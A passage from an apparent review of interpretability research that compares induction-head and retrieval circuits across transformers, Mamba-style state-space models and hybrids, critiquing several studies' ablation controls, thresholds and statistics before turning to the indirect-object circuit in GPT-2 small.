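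He and colleagues also followed one Pythia run through training. From step 20,000 onwards, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the share of prompt pairs on which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads they found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints and ranged from one head to five. Some differences between finished models may therefore reflect when training stopped as much as the starting seed. Researchers would need to compare several checkpoints from each run to separate the two effects.

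## One procedure applied to several transformer families

Transformers from different developers may share neither a design nor a dataset, whereas refits of one model share a design and usually a dataset. A researcher who adapts the method to each transformer has many chances to find the expected circuit. Two projects limit these chances by applying one procedure to a range of models. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, screens heads by where they attend and then ablates the ones that pass. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weights to work out which heads could pass information to each other, and uses ablation as a check.

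### Xu's screen-and-ablate recipe

The recipe starts by looking for heads whose output depends on the text. Xu runs a model on 2,000 prompts and records a head's output at the last token of each. The singular values σ_i of the resulting matrix measure how much of that output lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If p_i is σ_i² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, the participation ratio is

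exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

This is roughly the number of directions the head uses. A head that always writes the same vector has a ratio of 1, and one with p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has a ratio of about 2.8. Other authors often define the participation ratio as 1/Σ p_i², which would give 2.7 here, so values are comparable only if they use the same formula. Xu ranks heads by adding up how far the ratio exceeds 1 at each checkpoint saved during training.

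A high ratio doesn't reveal what a head does, so the next step tests for a particular attention pattern. For induction, each prompt has 256 tokens: some filler, then A and B, more filler, and a final A. Xu measures the attention from the final A to B, the same target that the prefix-matching score uses, and computes

selectivity = (attention to the target) / (1/(T − k))

where T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. A head that gives B 0.2 of its attention scores 0.2 × 255 = 51. Every head that scores at least 50 joins the candidate circuit.

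Xu's code can't be using exactly this formula. Attention never exceeds 1, so the formula can't give a score above 255, yet Xu reports an induction head at 681 and a previous-token head at 98 million. The code probably divides by the average attention that the head actually gives to other tokens, as one of the paper's tables does. The head in the example would then score about 64 if it spread the rest of its attention evenly. Scores also depend on prompt length. On prompts of 64 tokens, the same head would score only 13 by the printed formula, so the threshold of 50 is comparable across models only because their prompts are all the same length.

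Finally, Xu sets the outputs of all the candidate heads to zero and compares the result with a matched random control and an upper bound. The control removes the same number of other heads from each of the same layers. The upper bound removes every head in those layers, which shows how much damage is possible there.

### Six seeds of a small model

Xu tested the procedure most thoroughly on a 51-million-parameter model with eight layers of 16 heads, trained from six seeds. The training data were simple children's stories, some with a code word inserted early and a question about it later. The model had to answer with the code word, one of 512 possibilities.

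In one seed, the participation ratio of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to about 22 just as the model learned the task. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent after Xu removed either these heads or other heads.

| Heads removed | Step 800 | Step 4,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 84.3 | 99.5 |
| The four candidates | 39.6 | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 98.2 | 84.7 | not reported |
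| All 16 first-layer heads | 13.5 | 12.9 | not reported |

A figure caption in the paper gives the step-4,000 result as a fall from about 96% to 20%, which doesn't match the table, but both results show that the four heads made nearly all of the first layer's contribution to this task. Removing the heads one at a time had much less effect, and the largest drop was 25 points.

The candidates gave the code word 42 to 95 times as much attention as an average other token. Two of them, at 42 and 43, would have fallen below the threshold of 50. These heads also can't be induction heads in the usual sense, because they are in the first layer. They may just attend to any of the 512 code words, which a first-layer head can do.

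In each of the other five seeds, the recipe selected four to six heads, all in the last three layers. This fits the earlier evidence that retrained models can divide up a task differently, but a cross-check in one of these seeds suggests the recipe can miss important heads. Removing the four heads it selected lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing four unselected first-layer heads instead, those with the same numbers as the heads in the first seed's circuit, lowered it to 25.1%.

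Xu concludes that the two seeds share these heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, and the only random control Xu reports for this seed used heads from the last two layers. Any four first-layer heads might have had the same effect. The result does show that the participation ratio missed heads that mattered as much as the ones it found.

### Three models with a billion active parameters

Xu then applied the induction screen to Pythia 1B and to two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. It replaces the single MLP in each layer with 64 smaller ones and uses eight of them for each token, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Its attention heads are standard, so the screen needs no changes.

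The table shows how many of the 2,000 prompts each model completed correctly.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Intact | Circuit removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 81 (4.05%) | 5 (0.25%) | 88 (4.40%) |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 20 (1.00%) | 1 (0.05%) | 44 (2.20%) |
| OLMoE | 4 of 256 | 96 (4.80%) | 0 (0.00%) | 26 (1.30%) |

In all three models, removing three or four heads nearly eliminated the correct answers. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads had a similar effect, as the two-head account predicts. But the controls for the second experiment are weak. Xu reports the same three control figures as in the table above, even though the previous-token circuits have more heads and include other layers, so Xu seems to have reused the old controls.

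More seriously, the intact models fail on at least 95% of the prompts. They do perform some induction, since guessing among the 9,900 possible tokens for B would succeed only 0.01% of the time. But the ordinary one-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy. Xu's prompts are probably harder because only one token recurs, at the end, so the context contains little evidence that a repeat is coming.

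*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports that OLMo's average loss on the correct answer was 9.47 nats. Guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens would give a lower loss, 9.20 nats. The ablation therefore identifies heads behind a behaviour that OLMo hardly shows on this test.

With a baseline this low, the controls also vary widely. Xu repeated the control with eight more random draws, using the larger circuits that a threshold of 10 produces. In Pythia 1B, the nine random sets left accuracy anywhere from 0.65% to 36.05%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Xu could not find out why removing random heads could raise accuracy so much. Each control in the table comes from a single draw, so another draw could easily have given a different result.

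In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated 70 of the 96 correct answers, perhaps because the same layers contain other heads that help with induction. A test on ordinary web text is more convincing for this model. Where the next token had already appeared, removing the four-head circuit reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. I would trust the procedure more if Xu had run the main experiment on fully repeated sequences and measured loss as well as accuracy.

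### Thresholds and the "conserved" share of heads

Xu chose the threshold of 50 using Pythia-410M, where removing all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy to zero. Removing only the eight heads above a threshold of 100 left accuracy at 0.10%, or two correct answers out of 2,000.

In a later check, the best threshold differed for each model. OLMo needed only the two heads above 100, any threshold from 30 to 50 gave the same four heads in OLMoE, and Pythia 1B needed a threshold between 10 and 30. Xu reads this as evidence that the three models spread induction over different numbers of heads. However, in Pythia 1B, five, one or none of the original 81 correct answers survive, depending on the threshold. These counts are too small to support a claim about how the model organises induction.

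Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, and that this share stays constant as models grow. The figure comes from three models:

| Model | Heads examined | Heads with a recognised pattern | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 30 of 144 | 28 | 19.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 30 of 144 | 27 | 18.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 80 of 384 | 65 | 16.9% |

In each case, Xu examined only the top 20.8% of heads by participation ratio, so the share of all heads found to have a recognised pattern could not exceed 20.8%. It was slightly lower because most, but not all, of the examined heads had one. By Xu's count, however, at least 70% of Pythia-410M's heads have the first-token pattern, one of those recognised.

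Xu's second method measured a different quantity, the share of heads with some preference for the induction target, so its apparent agreement with the first figure does not confirm it. Xu counted the heads whose induction selectivity exceeded 99% of the values obtained with randomly chosen targets, and got 18.1% for Pythia-160M and 18.5% for Pythia-410M. In the larger models the share varied widely, from 4.7% in OLMo to 25.8% in Pythia 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu accordingly limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale, but even that seems too strong, because the design of the first method largely determined its result.

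### The same screen during training

A fixed threshold also selects different heads at different points in training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) applied the screen to about ten checkpoints from each of the three larger models. Within the first 0.3–2% of training, the screen already selected two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit. Yet the early and final circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.29–0.33 (the number of heads they share divided by the number in either).

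Both figures can be true because the early circuits contain heads that later drop out. If the final circuit has three heads and the early one has six, and they share two, the screen has found two thirds of the final circuit's heads, but the Jaccard index is only 2/7, or 0.29.

When Xu ablated the heads that had dropped out, those that had become duplicate-token heads still contributed to induction, but those that had become first-token heads no longer did. Screening only for induction attention therefore misses part of the circuit. In the 124-million-parameter model, by contrast, the same five heads passed the screen before and after a switch to a different collection of web text, but this extra training was short and the model was already well trained.

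Xu also tried to find circuits without specifying an attention pattern, by grouping heads that focus sharply on the same prompts. In Pythia 1B and OLMo, removing such a group did more damage than removing random heads. In OLMoE, the grouping looked statistically sound, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. For one group in Pythia 1B, the effect was 52.5 standard deviations from the controls when Xu measured the correct token's logit, but only 1.95 when Xu measured loss. Both figures rely on the spread of five controls, which is a poor basis for a figure as large as 52.5. By chance alone, a circuit would rank above all five controls one time in six.

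### A map computed from weights

Wang's method needs no prompts to find connections. Every head writes to the residual stream through one matrix, W, and reads from it through others. If R is one of a later head's reading matrices, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 when the reader ignores everything the writer produces, and it can reach 1 only if both use a single, identical direction. Elhage and colleagues introduced this score for pairs of heads in small models. Wang extends it to neurons and to the matrices that handle input and output tokens, and computes it for every possible pair in seven models.

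Suppose the residual stream had only four dimensions. A writer has 80% of its squared weight on the first dimension and 20% on the second. A reader has half of its squared weight on the first and half on the third. They share only the first dimension, so C² = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and C is about 0.63. A reader that used only the third and fourth dimensions would score 0 with this writer.

If the two matrices have random orientations, the average value of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In the example this is 0.25, so the first pair is more strongly coupled than chance. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, it is about 0.0013, equivalent to a C of 0.036. Comparing C rather than C² with 1/d would make almost every pair look connected.

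This chance level applies to any model, and randomly initialised models match it. In trained models, 70–89% of head pairs are more than two standard deviations above or below it, so the chance level is no use for deciding which pairs form a circuit. Wang instead compares each pair with others of the same type, separated by the same number of layers, and keeps the outliers. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads.

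A standard clustering algorithm then divides the connected heads into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contains the five heads with the highest induction scores. For all five, the strongest connection into the keys comes from the same previous-token head in an earlier layer. The method recovers the two-head circuit without using any text, although Wang needed attention scores to identify the community containing it. A strong coupling shows only that one head *could* use another's output, and testing whether it does requires an intervention.

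### Removing whole communities

Wang measured copying on 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Intact GPT-2 small has losses of 12.61 and 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40, so ablation can reduce the gain by far more than in Xu's test. Wang also used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

The table gives the percentage of the gain that each ablation destroyed. Layer-matched controls remove as many random heads from each layer as the community has there, while size-matched controls remove the same total number from outside the community, regardless of layer. Figures above 100% mean that the model predicted the repeat worse than the first block.

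| Model | Heads in community | Five top induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
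| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Removing the five top-scoring induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. A list of top-scoring heads is therefore not a complete circuit. Other heads may duplicate their function or compensate for their loss.

In GPT-2 small, removing the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9% of the copying gain, and removing the community's 24 other non-induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. Some of the 24 can probably supply the same information as the previous-token head, so most of the gain is lost only when all 25 are removed.

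The results for GPT-2 small and medium are convincing because the communities are fairly small and the controls did almost nothing. In Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched control is uninformative. The community contains more than half of the heads in 17 of the model's layers, so those layers don't have enough other heads to form a separate control. Wang had to include heads from the community itself, which made up 222 of the control's 443 heads. The control's 90.5% could mean that removing half the community is enough to stop copying, or that removing that many heads from those layers would stop it regardless of which heads were chosen.

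The size-matched control avoids the overlap. Removing 443 heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, so the model can copy without most of those heads. But the control heads come from different layers, so the layers may matter more than the particular heads. The community also contains 43% of the model's heads, which makes it a very loose description of a circuit.

GPT-Neo fails for another reason, as almost any ablation of this size seems to disrupt the model. Its layer-matched control removed 97.1% of the gain, even though only two of the control's 32 heads came from the community. Wang sensibly treats the result as a caveat instead of a successful replication.

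Wang also used the map to choose two directions in the residual stream that carry more information about position than about tokens. Deleting them destroyed 82–96% of the copying gain in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. However, deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. An increase of 8 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 3,000, on a geometric average, so the Pythia models lost much more than their ability to copy.

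### A test without attention heads

In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) looked for induction in the residual stream as a whole. Luick slightly shrank one token's vector before the first layer, then measured how much the stream changed at every later position. The text was a block of 64 random tokens, repeated once.

Suppose the block contains A followed by B, and the test shrinks the first B. In a model that performs induction, the stream should change at the second A, 63 positions after the first B, because that is where the model uses the first B to predict the next token. Luick found a peak at this distance in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL. In early layers the peak was usually at 64, where the same token recurs, and it moved to 63 in later layers.

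The shift took place in roughly layers 15 to 20 of 26 in Gemma and more gradually in GPT-2 XL, between about layers 15 and 30 of 48. In Llama, the peak moved back and forth in the early layers before settling. Attention and MLP layers contributed about equally to the final signal in Gemma, which the two-head account would not predict because it includes no role for MLPs.

Luick emphasises that the response is proportional in size to the perturbation in all three models. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any smooth function responds proportionally to a small enough change. The peak at 63 is more specific evidence. The test doesn't identify which components produce the peak, but it needs only a residual stream, so it could in principle work on models without attention heads.

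### Repeating a larger circuit in other models

Most of these tests use sequences in which a token's earlier occurrences are all followed by the same token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* uses harder sequences, made by shuffling chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". Here "c" is sometimes followed by "a" and sometimes by "b", so a model must use the preceding tokens to decide which earlier example to copy.

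In three Qwen2.5 models, the researchers found induction heads in later layers that learned to attend to the right successor as the sequence went on, while those in earlier layers did not. They also found "context-matching" heads, whose outputs indicate whether the current chunk is the same as the previous one. A simple classifier could detect this from some of these heads with more than 90% accuracy.

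One context-matching head attended to the previous token. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right context. In the basic two-head account, the induction head needs a previous-token head to find these successors at all. Here, other heads must have supplied that information, and the removed head helped the induction head choose among the successors.

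The researchers repeated some of the experiments on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four models had both types of head, and removing the context-matching heads reduced accuracy and made the induction heads worse at choosing the right successor. Three of these models come from other developers, so this is a good replication of the general pattern.

The control is weaker than Xu's. The researchers did not match the random heads by layer, and they excluded any head from which the classifier could read the context with more than 55% accuracy. Excluding partly informative heads makes the control less damaging and the contrast larger.

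### What carried over between models

| Method | Same in every model | Different or refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's recipe | Prompts, induction target, threshold of 50 | Best threshold, number of heads, reliability of the control |
| Wang's map | Coupling coefficient, chance level of 1/d | Cut-off for a connection, size of the community, usable control |
| Wang's two directions | Rule for choosing the directions | Source of position information |
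| Luick's perturbation | Peak one position before the repeated token | Layers where the peak appears |
| Hierarchical circuit | Types of head, 85% cut-off for context matching | Which heads have each role |

The parts that carried over are mostly definitions of what to measure, such as attention to the token after an earlier match. The cut-offs used to select heads from those measurements carried over less well. Even Wang's rule for choosing two directions had to change, because GPT-2 stores position information in a weight matrix that Pythia lacks. Wang instead estimated this information from Pythia's activations on random text.

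For a new transformer, it therefore makes sense to keep the prompts and target fixed and to report results at several thresholds, with several random controls for each. Tasks more complex than induction may also need a different target, as Xu found in a companion study.

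## Induction in state-space and hybrid models

A state-space model has a fixed-size state instead of attention weights, so researchers have needed other ways to find out whether it performs induction.

### How Mamba reads a sequence

Mamba is one of the most widely studied state-space language models. Like a transformer, it has a residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, describe how a layer moves information between positions:

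1. A short convolution blends the vector at each position with those at the three positions before it, using weights fixed in training.
2. The layer updates its state, keeping part of the old one and adding something computed from the blended vector.
3. It reads from the state to produce an output for the current position.

Leaving out some details, steps 2 and 3 are

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

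y_t = C_t h_t

where x_t is the blended vector at position t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t settles how much of the old state survives, B_t what the layer writes, and C_t what it reads out. All three depend on the current input, so Mamba can preserve something important while it passes over filler. Suppose the state is a single number, B_t is 1, and the inputs are 8, 0 and 0. If A_t is always 0.5, the state goes from 8 to 4 to 2. If A_t is 1 for the two zeros, the state stays at 8.

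Expanding the recurrence gives the contribution of an earlier input x_j to the output y_t:

C_t A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{j+1} B_j x_j

The factor in front of x_j works somewhat like an attention weight. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) uses such factors to treat parts of a state-space layer as heads. But a prefix-matching score computed from them would not be comparable to one computed from attention weights. The factors can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the usual maximum and chance level don't apply. There are also far more of them, since Falcon-Mamba-7B has 8,192 channels per layer, each with its own weights. Finally, x_j is already a blend of up to four tokens, so a large weight on position j doesn't show which token the model is using.

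| In a transformer | In a state-space model |
|---|---|
| Repeated tokens with a known right answer | Unchanged |
| Replacing a vector in the residual stream | Unchanged |
| Attention weight between two positions | Implied weight, or a patching test of which position matters |
| Ablating a head | Ablating a channel or a group of channels |
| Previous-token head | Possibly the short convolution |

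### Similar behaviour on repeated tokens

The simplest comparison uses only the models' predictions. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) tested four transformers and three recurrent models (Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B). In each prompt, one token (the anchor) appeared several times among random tokens and then once more at the end. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, all seven models favoured the tokens that had followed the anchor earlier, as induction would predict. Some models preferred early occurrences and others late ones, but this difference did not separate the transformers from the recurrent models.

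The models did differ on a harder test. The prompt contained five short sequences such as B A H and X A M, with 200 random tokens between them, and ended with X A. The right answer is M, but matching only on A would not favor M over H. The transformers and RecurrentGemma usually ranked the right token first, while Mamba and Falcon-Mamba did so less reliably. RecurrentGemma also has some local attention layers, so its success is weak evidence of what recurrence can do alone.

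Bajaj and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. In the transformers, they ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, which reduced the preference for the following token more than ablating random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons. The recurrent models have no such score, so they ranked channels by

s_c = E | u_c · ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂u_c |

where u_c is the channel's output and y is the right answer. Removing the top 5% of channels reduced the preference by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. With only 1% removed, random channels did more damage than the top-ranked ones in two of the three models.

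These ablations are not equivalent tests. An induction score selects heads by their attention pattern, whereas s_c selects channels by their effect on the right answer, so it would find important channels no matter how the model arrived at that answer. The researchers sensibly describe the channels as functionally analogous to induction heads and do not claim a one-to-one match.

### Tracing induction through Mamba

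Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to compare the mechanisms themselves, using Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. The models are similar in size and share a tokeniser and a training dataset, so architecture is the main difference between them.

Wang and colleagues began by training a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for every layer of both models, Pythia and Mamba. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

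| Compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Same Pythia, autoencoders retrained | 0.81 |

On this measure, changing the architecture made barely more difference than changing the seed. However, Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba, which tends to raise the best correlation. The closest matches were also mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Any language model needs to represent those, so these matches are weak evidence of shared computation. When the researchers matched individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity, so the result depends heavily on the unit of comparison.

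The circuit analysis is more informative. It used random sequences of the form A B … A and path patching, a version of activation patching that lets a replacement affect the output only along chosen routes. The researchers traced the information backwards:

1. They replaced one layer's state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. In layer 17, this lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. No other layer had an effect larger than about 2.
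2. They replaced the input to layer 17's state at one position at a time. Only the position *after* B mattered, with a drop of 9 to 17. Replacing the input at B itself had almost no effect.
3. They replaced what the convolution reads. Changing either A or B at its original position lowered the logit by 8 to 15.

The convolution therefore combines A and B at the token after B, and the state carries the pair forward until A appears again. In a transformer, the previous-token head instead writes information about A at B's position. Mamba's convolution could also combine the two tokens at B, and Wang and colleagues do not know why it does so one token later.

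Because of this delay, a prefix-matching score computed from Mamba's implied weights with the usual target, B, would measure one position too early. The score could be close to zero even in a model that performs induction well.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that they did not quantify how similar the circuits are. They traced the circuit in one small Mamba model and did not test whether the parts they found are sufficient on their own. Their data also do not rule out a role for other layers. When the two A's were 64 or 128 tokens apart, layer 12 had a larger effect than layer 20, the only secondary layer they mention.

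### Associative recall in seven architectures

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, made a more systematic comparison by training small two-layer models on associative recall. In this task, a model reads pairs of keys and values and then has to give the value for one of the keys:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The real sequences had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The researchers tested seven architectures at five sizes. To find out how each model solved the task, they used interchange interventions, another name for activation patching. They changed the first C to a different key, so the model could no longer determine which value belonged to C. Then they restored the original vector at a single position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the model produced the right answer again.

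If restoring the vector at "3" brings the answer back, the first layer stored the key alongside its value, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring the vector at the final C brings it back, the first layer had already retrieved the value. If restoring the vector at the first C brings it back, the second layer both links the key to its value and retrieves the value.

The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models.

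| Architecture | Intact | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, mostly failed to learn the task. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute. It stores each key at its value, as ordinary attention does. Mamba and DeltaNet also get most answers right, but restoring the value has no effect on them because their first layer has already completed the task.

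The interventions show that Based and Mamba work differently, although at their best they answered 99% and 91% of questions correctly. Similar behaviour is a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but it can't establish one. Even models of a single architecture can differ. In one of the smaller Mamba models, the interventions recovered the answer almost entirely at the key, so its second layer did the retrieval.

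### Inside a single Mamba layer

Arora and colleagues first called Mamba's method "direct retrieval", to distinguish it from induction. But the vectors they had restored lie between layers, and each Mamba layer contains both a convolution and a state, so the experiment could not separate the two. They suspected that the convolution contributed, because Mamba failed to learn the task without it. A convolution over only the current token was no better than none, but Mamba could learn the task when the convolution also covered the previous token.

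They therefore restored the output of the convolution itself. Ten of their Mamba models had learned the task to a useful degree, and in nine of these the key's information had moved to the *next* key (F in the example), directly after the value. Wang and colleagues had found the same one-token delay in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text. Two groups have thus found this delay using different models and tasks, which makes it the best-replicated finding about induction in Mamba so far.

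Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction, since it first associates each key with its value and later retrieves the pair. By that definition, Mamba and a transformer share a mechanism, but they do not if the definition also includes which components perform these steps or where they store the pair. Researchers comparing architectures should state which definition they are using.

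If one Mamba layer contains both steps, as this account holds, a one-layer Mamba should be able to do the task. It reached 96% accuracy, higher than the two-layer version, while one-layer attention models failed. Mamba's convolution has much the same function as the "smeared key" that let Olsson and colleagues produce induction in a one-layer transformer.

Removing the convolution doesn't always prevent induction. Arora and colleagues devised a second task in which a grammar generates the sequence and related tokens can be several positions apart, so a short convolution may not span them. Mamba learned this task even without convolutions, scoring 93.4%, slightly above Based. In these models, intervening at the value did most to restore the answer, as in a transformer. The same architecture can therefore learn either version of induction, depending on the task and the components available.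 All these results come from small models trained to answer only one kind of question, and answers in the grammar task are easier to guess because some pairs are more common than others.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues studied retrieval in pretrained models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must find the right option in the prompt as well as recall the answer.

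In the proposed mechanism, a gather head condenses each answer option into the last token of its line. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these summaries and selects the correct option. As in induction, one component prepares information at certain positions and another retrieves it, but the first step summarises a whole segment instead of recording the preceding token.

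To isolate the mechanism, they removed the later layers of three models. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only the heads or channels that seemed to carry out the two steps. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent.

| Model | Both steps kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B (state-space) | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
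| Falcon-Mamba-7B (state-space) | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Accuracy on tests of general knowledge hardly changed. In Llama, removing either step reduced MMLU accuracy to chance, 25%. The paper describes the state-space models similarly, but their accuracy stayed well above that when they lost only one step. Their two steps may be less strictly separated than Llama's, or other components may perform part of the same function.

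Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and state-space models converge on the same mechanism. Llamba is poor evidence for convergence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, including how each layer mixes positions. It isn't surprising that its gather and aggregate heads appear in the same layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is a better test, and eight of its channels were enough for 52.3%.

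The paper presents its conclusion as disagreeing with Arora and colleagues, and attributes the disagreement to their use of small models and artificial tasks. But Arora and colleagues also found two steps inside Mamba's layers, which resolves much of the conflict. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much detail a "mechanism" should include.

### Which part of a hybrid does the retrieval

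Hybrid models combine state-space layers with some attention, so researchers can ask which part a model relies on for retrieval. Zamba2-7B has about six state-space layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from passing anything to the final token, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

The stable knowledge score shows that the ablation did not simply break the model. But the researchers chose these nine heads for their effect on MMLU, and they report no comparison with nine random attention heads. When they instead ranked heads by a separate retrieval task, which asks for a value from a list of words and numbers, disabling the top ten lowered MMLU only from 65.1% to 63.0%. Disabling the top 60 lowered it to 36.2%. The top ten may have had little effect partly because Zamba2 reuses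 the same attention weights at several depths, so those ten entries are really two heads counted repeatedly. Disabling the same ten lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems much more, from 60.5% to 40.1%.

A replacement experiment gives stronger evidence that attention is better at the aggregate step. Bick and colleagues trained state-space layers separately to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then assembled them into a model that scored 33% on MMLU. They then put the original layers back one at a time. Most made little difference or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring one attention head in that layer raised the score to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%.

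Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) later built hybrids around this idea in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They ablated each of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B and ranked each head by how much its removal hurt retrieval from a list. They kept the top-ranked heads, replaced the others with state-space heads, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate a transformer. The next table compares hybrids that kept different numbers of attention heads.

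| Attention heads kept | Retrieval from a list (%) | Retrieval-heavy tasks, as % of Llama's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 95.8 |

Knowledge scores were about the same in all four. Which heads were kept mattered as well as how many. A hybrid that kept 96 heads in three evenly spaced layers reached only 82.1% of Llama's average on the retrieval-heavy tasks, while a different choice of three layers gave 95.5%.

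Bick and colleagues then ablated every head in the 20-head hybrid, one at a time. They counted a head as critical if retrieval accuracy fell below 70% without it. By this standard, 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 state-space heads were critical. The researchers had kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most in the original model, so the difference shows that these heads retained their role through training, not that attention heads in general are more likely to have that role.

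The counts also depend on the threshold. At 80%, there would be 14 critical attention heads and at least 20 critical state-space heads, although the proportion would still be far higher for attention. One state-space head, in layer 9, was nearly as important as any attention head, since accuracy fell to 1.6% without it. Shrinking the state-space heads' memory also reduced retrieval accuracy, from 99.3% at a state dimension of 64 to 90.0% at 8 and 72.6% at 4, even though all 20 attention heads were still in place.

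## The indirect-object circuit in other models and tasks

The best-studied circuit for ordinary language completes sentences in which one of two names is repeated. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A simple algorithm solves it by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other.

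In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"). It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, so on a geometric average the model gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

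The logit difference compares only the two names, so a model can be nearly perfect on this measure and mediocre on another. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

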